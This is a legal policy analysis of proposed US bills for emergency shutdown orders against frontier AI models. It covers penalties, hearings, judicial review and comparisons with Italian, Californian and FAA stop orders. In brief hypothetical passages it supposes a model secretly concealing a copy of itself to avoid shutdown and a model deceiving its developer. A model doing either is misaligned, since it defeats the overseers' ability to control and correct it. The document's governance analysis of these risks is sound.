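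The FRONTIER Act leaves out the word "active", so a court might read it a little more broadly, but a host would still have a serious argument. Naming the host in the order might not help. The Fifth Circuit explained in *Le Tourneau Co. of Georgia v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945) that an injunction binds a person in active concert "whether named or not", and that naming an outsider whom it does not otherwise affect cannot bind them. The plaintiffs in *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* instead proposed injunctions that would expressly bind service providers who had actual notice and handled money from the defendants' sales.

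Congress could go further than a court can and provide that an emergency order binds any company hosting the suspended model once it has actual notice, whether or not it is cooperating with the developer. The Secretary should also send the order to every known host when serving the developer, which would establish exactly when each host learned of it.

### A forgotten internal agent

Now suppose the developer cuts off its customers' access and shuts down every internal use it can find, but misses an agent that a former employee set up months earlier. The agent runs on the suspended model for another 12 days before the security team notices it and stops it the same afternoon.

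Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could owe up to $120 million, because the civil penalty doesn't require knowledge of the violation. Nobody would have committed a crime, since nobody knew the agent was running. If the security team had found it on the fifth day and let it run for a week because the work was useful, the violation would have been knowing from the fifth day, and probably willful.

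The maximum penalty under the Kill Switch Act would be $240 million, but the company might owe nothing if the missed agent fell under the bill's 30-day allowance for technical defects. The bill treats a company that searched hard the same as one that had never kept a list of its agents, which seems fair to the first but too generous to the second.

One argument for penalizing honest failures is that a developer penalized for agents it forgets will keep better records. Another is that the government often could not prove what the developer knew. But the penalty should be small when the developer has searched properly and reported what it found, or staff will learn to stop looking. This matters most if the model itself concealed a copy, because a developer that discovered the concealment would have the information the government needed, and a large automatic fine would give it a reason to keep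 quiet.

### A firm that cannot comply in time

The last case shows most clearly that a violation can be knowing without being blameworthy. An order gives a developer six hours to shut a model down, but one of the model's hosts needs two days. The developer is doing everything it can to stop, but its violation is knowing because it has read the order and knows that copies are still running.

Someone facing civil contempt for violating an injunction can plead a present inability to comply but must produce evidence of it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Rylander* (1983). Courts are usually unsympathetic to people who caused their own inability.

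The FRONTIER Act has no defense for a developer that cannot comply in time. A sensible Secretary would ask how long a shutdown takes before setting the order's timeline. If the timeline proved impossible, the developer could still owe the civil penalty, although a judge might reduce it to almost nothing. A criminal conviction would be very unlikely, because a developer that honestly tried to comply and failed has not willfully violated the order. The 2024 model law addressed the problem more directly by limiting its felony to failures to take steps within the person's power.

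A firm that can comply only at high cost is still able to comply. In June, Anthropic could not have justified continuing to serve everyone by pleading that it was unable to identify its foreign customers, because it could obey the order by cutting everyone off, which it did at great expense.

The excuse is also weaker for a firm that never built a working way to shut its model down. Under the Kill Switch Act, failing to maintain shutdown controls would itself be a violation, with a penalty of up to $2 million a day, so a firm could hardly use that failure to excuse operating the model after an order. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require such controls, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to prepare for an order that might never come.

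Congress could answer that argument by adding a narrow defense to the FRONTIER Act. A developer would have to prove that it took every available step, that it immediately told the Secretary which copies were still running, and that reasonable preparation would not have prevented the delay. It would lose the defense once it could stop the model but did not.

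## Whether a firm may keep operating while it contests the order

A chief executive who is sure that an emergency order is unlawful can shut the model down and then challenge the order. Or she can keep the model running and, if the government sues or prosecutes her, argue in her defense that the order was invalid. Lawyers call that defense a collateral challenge.

Neither bill before the House would let a firm keep operating just because it had filed a challenge. The FRONTIER Act would make the firm wait longer than the other bill would before a judge could suspend the order, although it looks more careful in most respects.

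### Obey first, challenge afterward

When the order comes from a court, American law generally requires a firm to obey it until a court reverses it, even if the order was unlawful. In 1946 the federal government was running the country's coal mines and obtained a temporary court order against a strike. The miners' union struck anyway, arguing that a federal statute barred judges from issuing such orders in labor disputes. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court found the order lawful, but a majority also agreed that the union's conviction for criminal contempt would stand even if it was not.

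The rule can protect a bad order. In April 1963 a judge in Birmingham, Alabama, barred civil rights protesters from marching without a permit. Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers marched without first asking the judge to lift the ban. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld their jail sentences by five votes to four and refused to consider whether the ban was constitutional. Two years later it overturned Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for one of the same marches. The city had prosecuted him under its parade ordinance, and a person charged with breaking an ordinance may argue at trial that it is unconstitutional.

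The rule has exceptions. The Court suggested in *Walker* that the ministers might have had a defense if the ban had been transparently invalid, or if they had challenged it and met with delay. The rule also applies mainly to punishment, so if a higher court finds that an injunction was wrong, the party that obtained it usually loses any compensation for the breach.

The rule does not automatically apply to an order from a cabinet secretary. Courts justify it by the respect owed to a neutral judge, and a secretary who suspends a model is a party to the dispute. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that someone facing enforcement of an agency's order may normally argue that the agency got the law wrong. Congress can remove that defense, but must do so clearly.

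A developer that ignored an order under the FRONTIER Act could still come under the strict rule if the Attorney General obtained an injunction, because it would then be defying a judge. Anthropic's draft bill is the strictest on defiance because every suspension would come from a judge, so a firm that kept operating could be guilty of contempt even if the suspension was a mistake.

### The hearing before the Secretary

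Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may request an expedited hearing within 10 days after the Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The model stays off in the meantime, though the bill seems to let the Secretary suspend or narrow the order as part of the hearing.

The developer would be asking the Secretary to overturn the Secretary's own order. A hearing officer may preside, but the Secretary chooses that officer. American courts usually accept this arrangement. It is most useful for correcting honest mistakes. For example, if officials had confused two versions of a model, the developer could show them the records. A Secretary acting on a grudge would be much harder to persuade.

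The Secretary must give the developer any technical assessment, any written reasons for skipping advance notice, and "all information" behind the order. The bill makes no exception for classified material or for a rival company's confidential report. A Secretary who had secret intelligence that foreign spies were using a model would have to show it to the developer or not rely on it. Congress would probably want to add a procedure for lawyers with security clearances to review such evidence.

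The Secretary must also prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Office of Rep. Trahan summarizes this as the burden of justifying the order, which sounds more demanding than the text. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules use the same term for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a hearing officer adopted that definition, the Secretary could win without showing that the danger was more likely than not. That may be acceptable for a provisional order, which is meant to be issued before the evidence is complete.

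Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer can ask for a hearing. An order may also bind a cloud company that hosts the model, and it would cut off customers like Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June suspension while Anthropic negotiated. The cloud company and the customers would have to rely on the developer to contest the order.

### How long each step takes

The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing if that comes sooner. The Secretary has to issue any final order before then, but cannot do so until the hearing is decided or the time to request one has run out. Counting from the day of service, the latest dates are:

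| Developer requests a hearing | Decision due | Provisional order lapses | A final order issued on the day of lapse runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Day 32 | Day 39 | Day 129 |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 135 |
| Never | No decision | Day 45 | Day 135 |

Asking early can therefore shorten the order by up to about a week, but a request on day 8 or later makes no difference, because the 45-day limit would end the order by then anyway. The reduction also depends on the Secretary deciding on time. If the developer asked on day 2 and the Secretary decided on day 38 instead of day 32, the order would last six days longer, until day 45. The bill sets no penalty for a late decision, so the Secretary could prolong the order by missing the deadline.

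If a developer skips the hearing to reach a judge sooner, the Secretary could issue a final order as early as day 11 but could also wait until day 45. The government decides when the case can go to court, and the developer can only limit the wait.

### Getting a judge to suspend a final order

Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., the only court allowed to hear the case. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible. Either side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment.

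Suppose the Secretary issues the final order on day 45 and the developer sues the same day. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, Judge Lin took 17 days to block the government's measures temporarily and 171 days to reach a judgment. At that pace, the developer would get a ruling on temporary relief around day 62 and a judgment around day 216, long after the order had expired or been renewed. Most developers would therefore care more about a stay than about the final judgment.

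The FRONTIER Act makes a stay hard to get. Judges normally decide whether to suspend an order by considering how likely the challenger is to win, how much irreparable harm each side would suffer, and what the public interest requires. They can do this in days because they are predicting the outcome of the case rather than deciding it. Under the Act, however, the court may stay a final order "only if" it determines that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would require the judge to decide the case before pausing the order, when a pause would be of little use.

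Under another clause, a lawsuit does not suspend the order "unless the district court orders otherwise", which suggests the drafters expected some early stays. A judge might reconcile the two clauses by ruling quickly on a single legal defect, such as a missing written finding. If Congress wants judges to be able to pause a doubtful order, it should give them the usual test for a stay, perhaps with an instruction to weigh public safety heavily.

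The court would mostly defer to the Secretary on the facts, because a decision is arbitrary only if it ignores important evidence or makes no sense. It would not have to defer on the meaning of the statute, since federal judges have interpreted statutes for themselves since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A developer's best argument may therefore be about the word "imminent", which the bill defines loosely, rather than about what its model can do.

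The judge could also limit an order instead of suspending it. If the government's evidence concerned anonymous customers asking for cyber weapons, the judge might let hospitals keep using the model.

### An order that lapses before a court can review it

No court may review, enjoin or stay a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final order. After that, a court can examine the provisional order too. If the Secretary never issues a final order, no court can ever review the provisional one.

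Read literally, the bill would allow the Secretary to suspend a model for 45 days on flimsy evidence and let the order expire without ever having to defend it in court under the statute. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but a single order could still do lasting damage to a business.

The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary", violates the Constitution. A developer could argue that Congress had delegated too much power. But the exception does not clearly cover an objection to a particular order, such as a claim that the Secretary suspended a model because of its political answers. Judges would probably hear such an objection anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) notes that courts look for the clearest evidence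 of Congress's intent before concluding that a statute bars constitutional claims.

A developer might challenge ordinary legal errors under the exclusivity clause, which lets it sue over a suspension "not taken in accordance with this section". If the Secretary issued a second provisional order on the same facts as the first, the developer could argue that the order did not accord with section 8. The government would reply that Congress wrote the exclusivity clause for suspensions under other laws and dealt with provisional orders separately. The government has the better reading, since the developer's version would allow court challenges to almost any provisional order, and the bar on those challenges would have little effect.

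It is reasonable to argue for keeping judges out at first, because a judge with no technical staff could let a dangerous model restart after one afternoon of argument, and the harm might be irreversible. But that risk better justifies a short delay, or a demanding test for a stay, than a complete bar on review. Congress could let the Washington court review a provisional order once the Secretary has ruled on the hearing, and let the developer continue the case after the order lapses. The model would stay off in the meantime, and the Secretary would know that they might have to defend any order before a judge.

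### The Kill Switch Act's shorter route

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The request does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request not answered by then counts as refused. The bill does not require a hearing, give the company access to the evidence, or put the burden of proof on the government.

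However, the company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the bill doesn't require it to wait. In principle, it could ask the court for a stay on the first day, under the usual test. It would do better not to ask the Secretary to reconsider at the same time, because the D.C. Circuit has generally treated a decision as not final for a party that is still asking the agency to change it. Even a company that used the full 48 hours and got no answer could go to court after a week. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to wait more than five weeks if the Secretary used all the available time.

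So the bill with fewer protections inside the department lets a firm get to court sooner. The court might not act quickly, though. In Anthropic's similar petition against the Pentagon, the court scheduled argument for May 19, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and did not rule until late September. Appeals judges also work from the agency's written record and do not hear witnesses. If Homeland Security had written only two pages about why it shut a model down, the court would have little to examine and might send the case back for a fuller explanation.

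The deadlines are also a problem because a Kill Switch order has no end date. If a company fixed its model three months after the order, both the 48-hour and 60-day periods would have passed. The company could ask the Secretary to lift the order and try to sue if the Secretary refused, but it would first have to convince the court that the refusal was a new decision. A right to apply every 30 days to have the order lifted, and to receive a written answer, would solve this.

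### Challenging an export control order

A developer facing another order like the one in June would have weaker rights than either bill would give it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people sue over arbitrary agency decisions. A company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the department agrees to suspend it.

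That leaves constitutional claims and the claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers, which Legion made. The Supreme Court made claims of that second kind hard to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), comparing them to a Hail Mary pass in football. The argument that using a hosted model is not an export might be one of the few that could succeed, because it concerns what the law covers rather than how wisely officials used it.

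Waiting to contest the order in a criminal prosecution might not help either. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), the Ninth Circuit refused to let exporters facing criminal charges contest the Commerce Secretary's decision to control the goods they had shipped. A developer could probably still argue that it had exported nothing, but that argument is untested, and the developer's executives could go to prison if it failed.

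In June, lack of time was a greater obstacle to contesting the order than legal doctrine was. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), which is too short to brief a judge on the meaning of "export". Customers knew even less than Anthropic did. Baker McKenzie's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* could report only that the directive was "apparently" based on national security concerns.

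### Can the government act before a hearing?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which usually means holding a hearing first. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required federal inspectors to halt surface mining at once if they found an imminent danger to the public. The mine operators wanted a hearing before the shutdown, but the Court held that a prompt one afterward was enough.

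An order against an AI model is easy to defend on the same ground. If an AI agent is attacking a power company, the government should not have to hold a hearing before it can order the model suspended. The FRONTIER Act gives firms more protection than the mining law in one way, because it requires notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time for them.

But the mining law also let operators seek relief quickly. They could ask for a temporary release from the order, and the Interior Department had to answer within five days. If it refused, they could go to court. An order expired after 30 days unless the department had held a hearing near the mine. A developer under the FRONTIER Act might wait 40 days for a decision and could not go to court until there was a final order. *Hodel* therefore supports the power to stop a model without a hearing, but gives much less support to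 the long wait that follows.

The government could argue that frontier models are harder to assess than mines. An inspector can see that a slope is about to collapse, while evaluators may need weeks to work out why a model deceived its developer. That is a good reason to give the department time before its final decision, but not to make a developer wait just as long for someone to look at an obvious error. The bill could easily require an answer to requests for temporary relief within five days.

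Due process also limits how much evidence the government can withhold. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred review of the President's decision, but the court still held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. On that reasoning, Anthropic would have had a reasonable complaint about the June letter, which gave it no specific facts. The FRONTIER Act's hearing would easily meet the standard. The Kill Switch Act does not entitle the company to any evidence, so Homeland Security would have to provide some anyway or risk losing in court.

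### Penalties that make a challenge too risky

A right to challenge an order is of little use to a company if exercising it could ruin the company. In the early 1900s, Minnesota cut the rates that railroads could charge and threatened them and their employees with fines and prison for charging more. A railroad could test the new rates in court only by breaking the law and risking those penalties if it lost. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to deter anyone from bringing a test case were unconstitutional.

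The FRONTIER Act's daily fines and prison terms would deter almost any developer from running a model just to test an order. But a developer can obey a final order and sue the same day without risking a penalty, though it loses revenue while it waits. The railroads in *Young* could not do this, so the case is a weak objection to the rules on final orders. It is a stronger objection to a provisional order that lapses, because the developer cannot sue after obeying and risks penalties if it disobeys.

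In later cases, courts have explained when heavy penalties are acceptable. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), a Wyoming mining company asked for a court ruling on a labor dispute before facing any fine under the mine safety law. The Supreme Court refused to allow this, partly because the company would not have to pay until a review commission and an appeals court had heard its arguments.

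*General Electric v. Jackson* (2010) involved something closer to an emergency order. The Environmental Protection Agency can order a company to clean up a toxic site, and the company cannot challenge the order until the agency sues. The D.C. Circuit rejected General Electric's argument that the threat of daily fines and triple damages left it no real choice but to obey. The court reasoned that a company could refuse and wait for the lawsuit, and would pay only if a judge found that the order was proper, that the company had willfully refused without sufficient cause, and that a penalty was appropriate.

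Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company that obeys can go to court, but a company that refuses loses most of the protections in the General Electric case. It cannot raise sufficient cause as a defense, and in a suit to enforce a final order the judge cannot consider whether the order was proper. Letting a company refuse an order in good faith makes sense for toxic waste, since the site will usually be about as dangerous next year. A model that is helping someone build a weapon is a more urgent danger, so Congress has good reason to reward obedience instead. But this is fair only if the company that obeys gets a prompt court hearing, which the bill does not guarantee for the first 45 days.

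### Arguing in court that the order was invalid

If a developer keeps running its model despite the order and the Attorney General sues, can the developer defend itself by showing that the order was unlawful?

In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a meat dealer who had sold beef above the wartime price limit. He could not argue at his trial that the limit was invalid, because Congress had given a special court sole authority to hear such challenges and he had not brought one there. The Court also accepted that the special court could not suspend the price rules while it considered a challenge.

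The Supreme Court read *Yakus* narrowly in the *McLaughlin* case, a dispute over unwanted advertising faxes. It sorted statutes into three groups. Some, such as the Clean Air Act, expressly bar defendants from contesting an agency's action in an enforcement case. Others expressly allow it. Where Congress has done neither, the defendant may contest the agency's reading of the law. Giving one court exclusive power to "determine the validity" of an order is not enough to remove the defense. In *Yakus*, the statute had a second sentence that barred other courts from considering validity, and the Court stressed the need for speed in wartime.

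The FRONTIER Act clearly treats final orders as the Clean Air Act does, providing that the order's validity "may not be reexamined" in an enforcement action. A developer that misses its chance to sue cannot raise the same arguments later. That seems fair to a company that received the order and had lawyers ready to challenge it, but it is harsher on a cloud host that learned of the order secondhand. The Court warned in a footnote that barring such defenses raises serious due process questions, especially for people who had no good reason to sue earlier.

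It is also unclear whether the bar applies in criminal cases. It covers an "action" under the enforcement subsection, while the Clean Air Act refers to "civil or criminal proceedings". A defendant facing prison would argue that a prosecution is not an "action", and that Congress mentions criminal proceedings when it means to include them.

Whether a defendant may contest a provisional order is a harder question. The clause against reexamination mentions only final orders, which suggests that a defendant may. But a separate clause denies every court the power to "review, enjoin, set aside, suspend, limit, or stay" a provisional order before a final order exists. The government would argue that a judge who heard the defense would be reviewing the order. The developer would answer that the words around "review" all describe relief a court can grant to a challenger, and that a judge who refuses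 to impose a fine grants none of them. The Supreme Court used almost the same reasoning about the fax statute, so the developer would have a good chance, though the word "review" is broader than anything in that law.

The developer's position would be strongest if the government wanted to imprison someone. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), prosecutors charged two men with returning to the country after deportation. At their deportation hearing, the immigration judge had not made sure they understood their right to appeal. The Supreme Court held that the government could not rely on the deportation orders to convict them, because the flawed hearing had deprived them of any chance of court review. It distinguished *Yakus* mainly because the meat dealer in that case had been able to challenge the price rule in another court.

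An executive who broke a provisional order that later lapsed would have had no court in which to challenge it. Prosecutors could argue that she had a hearing before the Secretary, that she could have obeyed for 45 days, and that an emergency resembles a war. They might persuade some judges, but section 8 is most likely to fail in court where it allows up to ten years in prison for breaking an order that no judge was allowed to review. Congress could save this provision by letting a defendant contest a provisional order whenever no final order followed.

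A recent case shows that a firm can win the right to make this argument and still lose its business. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui, a Chinese company, to sell Jupiter Systems, which makes video display equipment for the American military. According to the Congressional Research Service, Suirui missed the deadline, and the Justice Department sued in February 2026. Suirui argued that the government had not shown it the evidence. The department replied that only the D.C. Circuit could hear that objection.

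The judge let Suirui raise the defense because nothing in the statute barred constitutional defenses in an enforcement case. The judge did not have to decide whether the President was right about the danger, since both sides agreed that courts could not review that. The judge then found that Suirui had probably received enough information and, on May 26, put an outside receiver in charge of Jupiter while the case continued.

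According to Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), the judge refused on June 3 to suspend the receivership during an appeal. Two weeks later the receiver reported that Jupiter would run out of cash by mid-July. The judge blamed much of the harm on Suirui's delays. A court might treat a defiant AI developer the same way, since under the FRONTIER Act the judge must issue an injunction "or other order requiring compliance". In an extreme case, such an order could hand control of a data center to someone else.

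### Fines that an agency imposes by itself

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases about money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud through its in-house judges. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security set a fine after a hearing inside the department, and it does not mention a jury.

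The Supreme Court softened the rule in June 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the Commission's procedure because the fines did not oblige anyone to pay. If a company refused, the government had to sue and prove its whole case to a jury, as though the Commission had never found any facts. Until then the company owed no interest, and the Commission could not hold the unpaid fine against it.

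The Kill Switch Act contains none of these protections. It does not require a fresh trial before the government collects a fine, and it directs the Secretary to consider a company's previous violations when setting one, so a finding that no jury reviewed could increase the next fine. Homeland Security would point out that the bill gives it no express power to seize the money and lets it refer violations to the Attorney General. In the AT&T case, the Court was willing to treat words such as "assess" and "impose" as less final than they sound. But general debt-collection rules may let the government deduct an unpaid fine from a tax refund, one of the powers that troubled the Court in *Jarkesy*.

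Homeland Security could also argue that no jury right applies. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court has allowed agencies to decide some cases about "public rights", including cases under statutory standards with no counterpart in the common law. Disobeying an order to shut down an AI model resembles a traditional common-law claim much less than fraud does. The argument might work, but in *Jarkesy* the Court treated the exception warily and called the punitive remedy the most important consideration.

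Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the communications law. The Secretary would propose a fine, and the company could pay it or insist on a jury trial. This would delay collection of the fine but not the shutdown, because the jury right concerns the fine and the order would already be in force.

The FRONTIER Act has less trouble here because the Attorney General must sue for the penalty, and a developer could ask for a jury to decide whether it broke the order. The jury would not decide whether the model was dangerous, because the developer cannot contest the validity of a final order in the penalty suit. A developer might object that this leaves the most important fact in the case to the Secretary. The government would answer that the penalty is for disobeying the order, whether or not the model was dangerous. The government is probably right, so a developer that thinks the Secretary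 was mistaken would need to show it in the earlier challenge to the order.

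## Whether stop orders are obeyed and corrected: experience from other regimes

Most companies that receive a stop order obey it and then negotiate, as Anthropic did in June 2026, so few need these defenses. In the four older cases below, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek; California suspended the driverless taxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary; and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Only DeepSeek kept serving customers after the order.

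| Order | Trigger | When the activity stopped | How long the order lasted | Known court challenge to the stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 30, 2023 | Data breach and privacy concerns | Within two days | 29 days | None | Service returned with changes |
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 30, 2025 | Privacy violations | App withdrawn just before the order; website stayed up | Apparently still in force | None | Partial obedience |
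| Cruise, California, October 24, 2023 | A taxi dragged a pedestrian | Same day | Never lifted | None | Owner closed the taxi business |
| Boeing 737 MAX, United States, March 13, 2019 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Same day | 20 months | None | Planes returned after a redesign |

### ChatGPT's month offline in Italy

The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot has to process what its users type, so a company banned from using Italians' data cannot legally offer them a chatbot.

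According to OpenAI's account in a judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante acted after press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT on March 20, 2023. The Garante's president issued the order alone ten days later, and the other members ratified it on April 8. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported on April 1 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and immediately stop offering ChatGPT in Italy.

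OpenAI then went to the regulator instead of a court. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the company offered a meeting on April 3, held a video call with the regulator on April 5 and asked for the order to be withdrawn. On April 11 the Garante set nine conditions and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by April 30. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, give them a way to object, and ask users their age. It also had to let people correct false statements about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have their data deleted. ChatGPT was available in Italy again on April 28, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

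The FRONTIER Act would require every order to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Garante's list is a good example of how to write them. OpenAI could tell whether it had met each condition, and meeting the first seven was enough to suspend the ban. The Garante let OpenAI finish slower work, including a plan for verifying users' ages, after the service had returned.

None of the Garante's nine conditions concerned the security of users' data, although a breach had prompted the order. The Garante used the shutdown to obtain wider changes, much as the Commerce Department later used an export control to get a jailbreak fixed. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with real improvements to a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and doubts that OpenAI would have made them voluntarily. That may be so, but getting good results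 this way gives a regulator a reason to stop a service before establishing that it is dangerous.

No court has decided whether the ban was justified. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not run a public information campaign, one of the nine conditions. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. A judge at the Tribunale di Roma suspended it in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it a year later without considering most of the company's arguments. She ruled that the Garante should have handed its case to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI had acquired a European base in Ireland while that case was pending. She also wrote that any national regulator can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, so the ruling leaves the power to issue emergency orders intact.

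### DeepSeek's website stayed up

The Garante sent DeepSeek questions on January 28, 2025. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the app was gone but that registered users could still log in through the website. On January 30 it ordered the two companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, effective on receipt. Unlike the order that let ChatGPT return, this one listed no steps that would end the ban.

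Garante Privacy's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced that the regulator "blocks DeepSeek", but Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, found that the website still worked and that people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it.

The best evidence on whether DeepSeek stayed available in Italy after the Garante's order comes from Italy's competition authority, which was investigating whether the company did enough to warn users that its chatbot sometimes invents facts. The authority's decision (AGCM, 2025) describes the web chat as accessible from Italy since November 2023 and mentions no interruption. It also records a test on December 10, 2025, more than ten months after the order, in which the chatbot answered a question asked in Italian.

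DeepSeek could probably have blocked most Italian users. It promised the competition authority that it would show its terms of use in Italian to anyone with an Italian internet address, and a company that can recognize those addresses can also refuse them. It also attended a hearing and agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box. DeepSeek seems to have cooperated with the competition authority, which let it keep its Italian users, but disregarded the authority that told it to stop serving them.

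The Garante had little leverage over DeepSeek, which had no offices outside China. Longo reports that the Garante wrote to an association of internet providers but could not require them to block the site. Italian law allows blocking for pirated football broadcasts and illegal betting, but not for privacy violations. The Garante complained that without a power to block, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures". In 2025 it also ordered the British Virgin Islands operator of Clothoff, an app that produces fake nude images of real people, to stop, and it may have the same trouble enforcing that order.

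Sources disagree about whether the order against DeepSeek still applies. Cross-Border Data Forum called the ban "continuing" in March 2026 and said it had effectively excluded the service from Italy. The ban probably does still apply, but the competition authority's test suggests that it did not effectively exclude the service. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice center, says that the service returned after DeepSeek made commitments on data protection. But no published decision lifts the order, and ECC-Net Italia's description fits ChatGPT in 2023 much better.

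An American order against a foreign developer could fail in the same way. If the company had no staff, assets or important customers in the United States, the government would have to act through app stores, cloud companies or internet providers.

### A prison sentence that depends on a victim

The order warned DeepSeek that disobedience could lead to fines and a criminal penalty under Article 170 of Italy's privacy code. The fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Article 170 sets a prison term of three months to two years.

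The criminal penalty is harder to use than the warning suggests. Since a 2021 amendment, it applies only if the disobedience causes concrete harm to someone whose data the company handled, and only if that person files a complaint. A user in Italy who likes DeepSeek and keeps using it has no reason to file one.

No prosecution of an AI company under Article 170 has become public. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) counts 65 referrals to prosecutors in 2025, up from 16 the year before, of which 54 concerned sexual images shared without consent. The other offenses it lists are monitoring workers remotely, breaking into computer systems and making false statements to the regulator. A prosecution could still have begun without a referral, because a victim can go directly to the police. The same summary mentions the DeepSeek order but reports no penalty for ignoring it.

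Requiring a victim makes some sense in privacy law, where many breaches hurt nobody. It would be a poor rule for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the government could not prosecute until after an attack. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by making willful disobedience itself the crime.

### Two pauses in training

The Italian orders concerned services already in use, but Ireland's data protection regulator has twice stopped companies from training on Europeans' data, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In June 2024, after talks with the regulator, Meta agreed to pause a plan to train its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It resumed the plan nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way for users to object and more protection for personal data.

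In August 2024 the regulator urgently asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. Anthropic's draft bill would also require the government to go to a judge, and the Irish case suggests that a company may give in before the judge rules.

But neither company had to stop training altogether, since each could continue with other data. Abandoning a half-finished training run would cost far more, so a company would have a stronger reason to fight an order to do so. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether the company had stopped.

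### The European Union's new power over models

The Garante had to use a privacy law against ChatGPT because Europe had no law on AI models in 2023. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission act against providers of general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A withdrawal normally stops new users from getting a product, while a recall also tries to take it back from existing users or disable it for them.

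The Act calls this a request, but it is closer to an order because the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for intentionally or negligently failing to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. A firm with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would take 150 days to reach that amount. Failing to comply with the Commission's request would not carry a prison sentence.

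The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission adopts a measure, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. The Act sets no 90-day limit like the FRONTIER Act's.

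Model providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but Articles 93 and 101 took effect only a year later. The Commission does not appear to have used either in the four months since, so nobody knows how quickly it can act or whether a large American developer would comply.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, finds that the European regime covers more models and more kinds of harm, including violations of people's rights, than any American state law. The Commission could therefore act in cases that fall far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties. But Article 93 applies to what a provider puts on the market, so it is of little use against a model that a company uses only internally.

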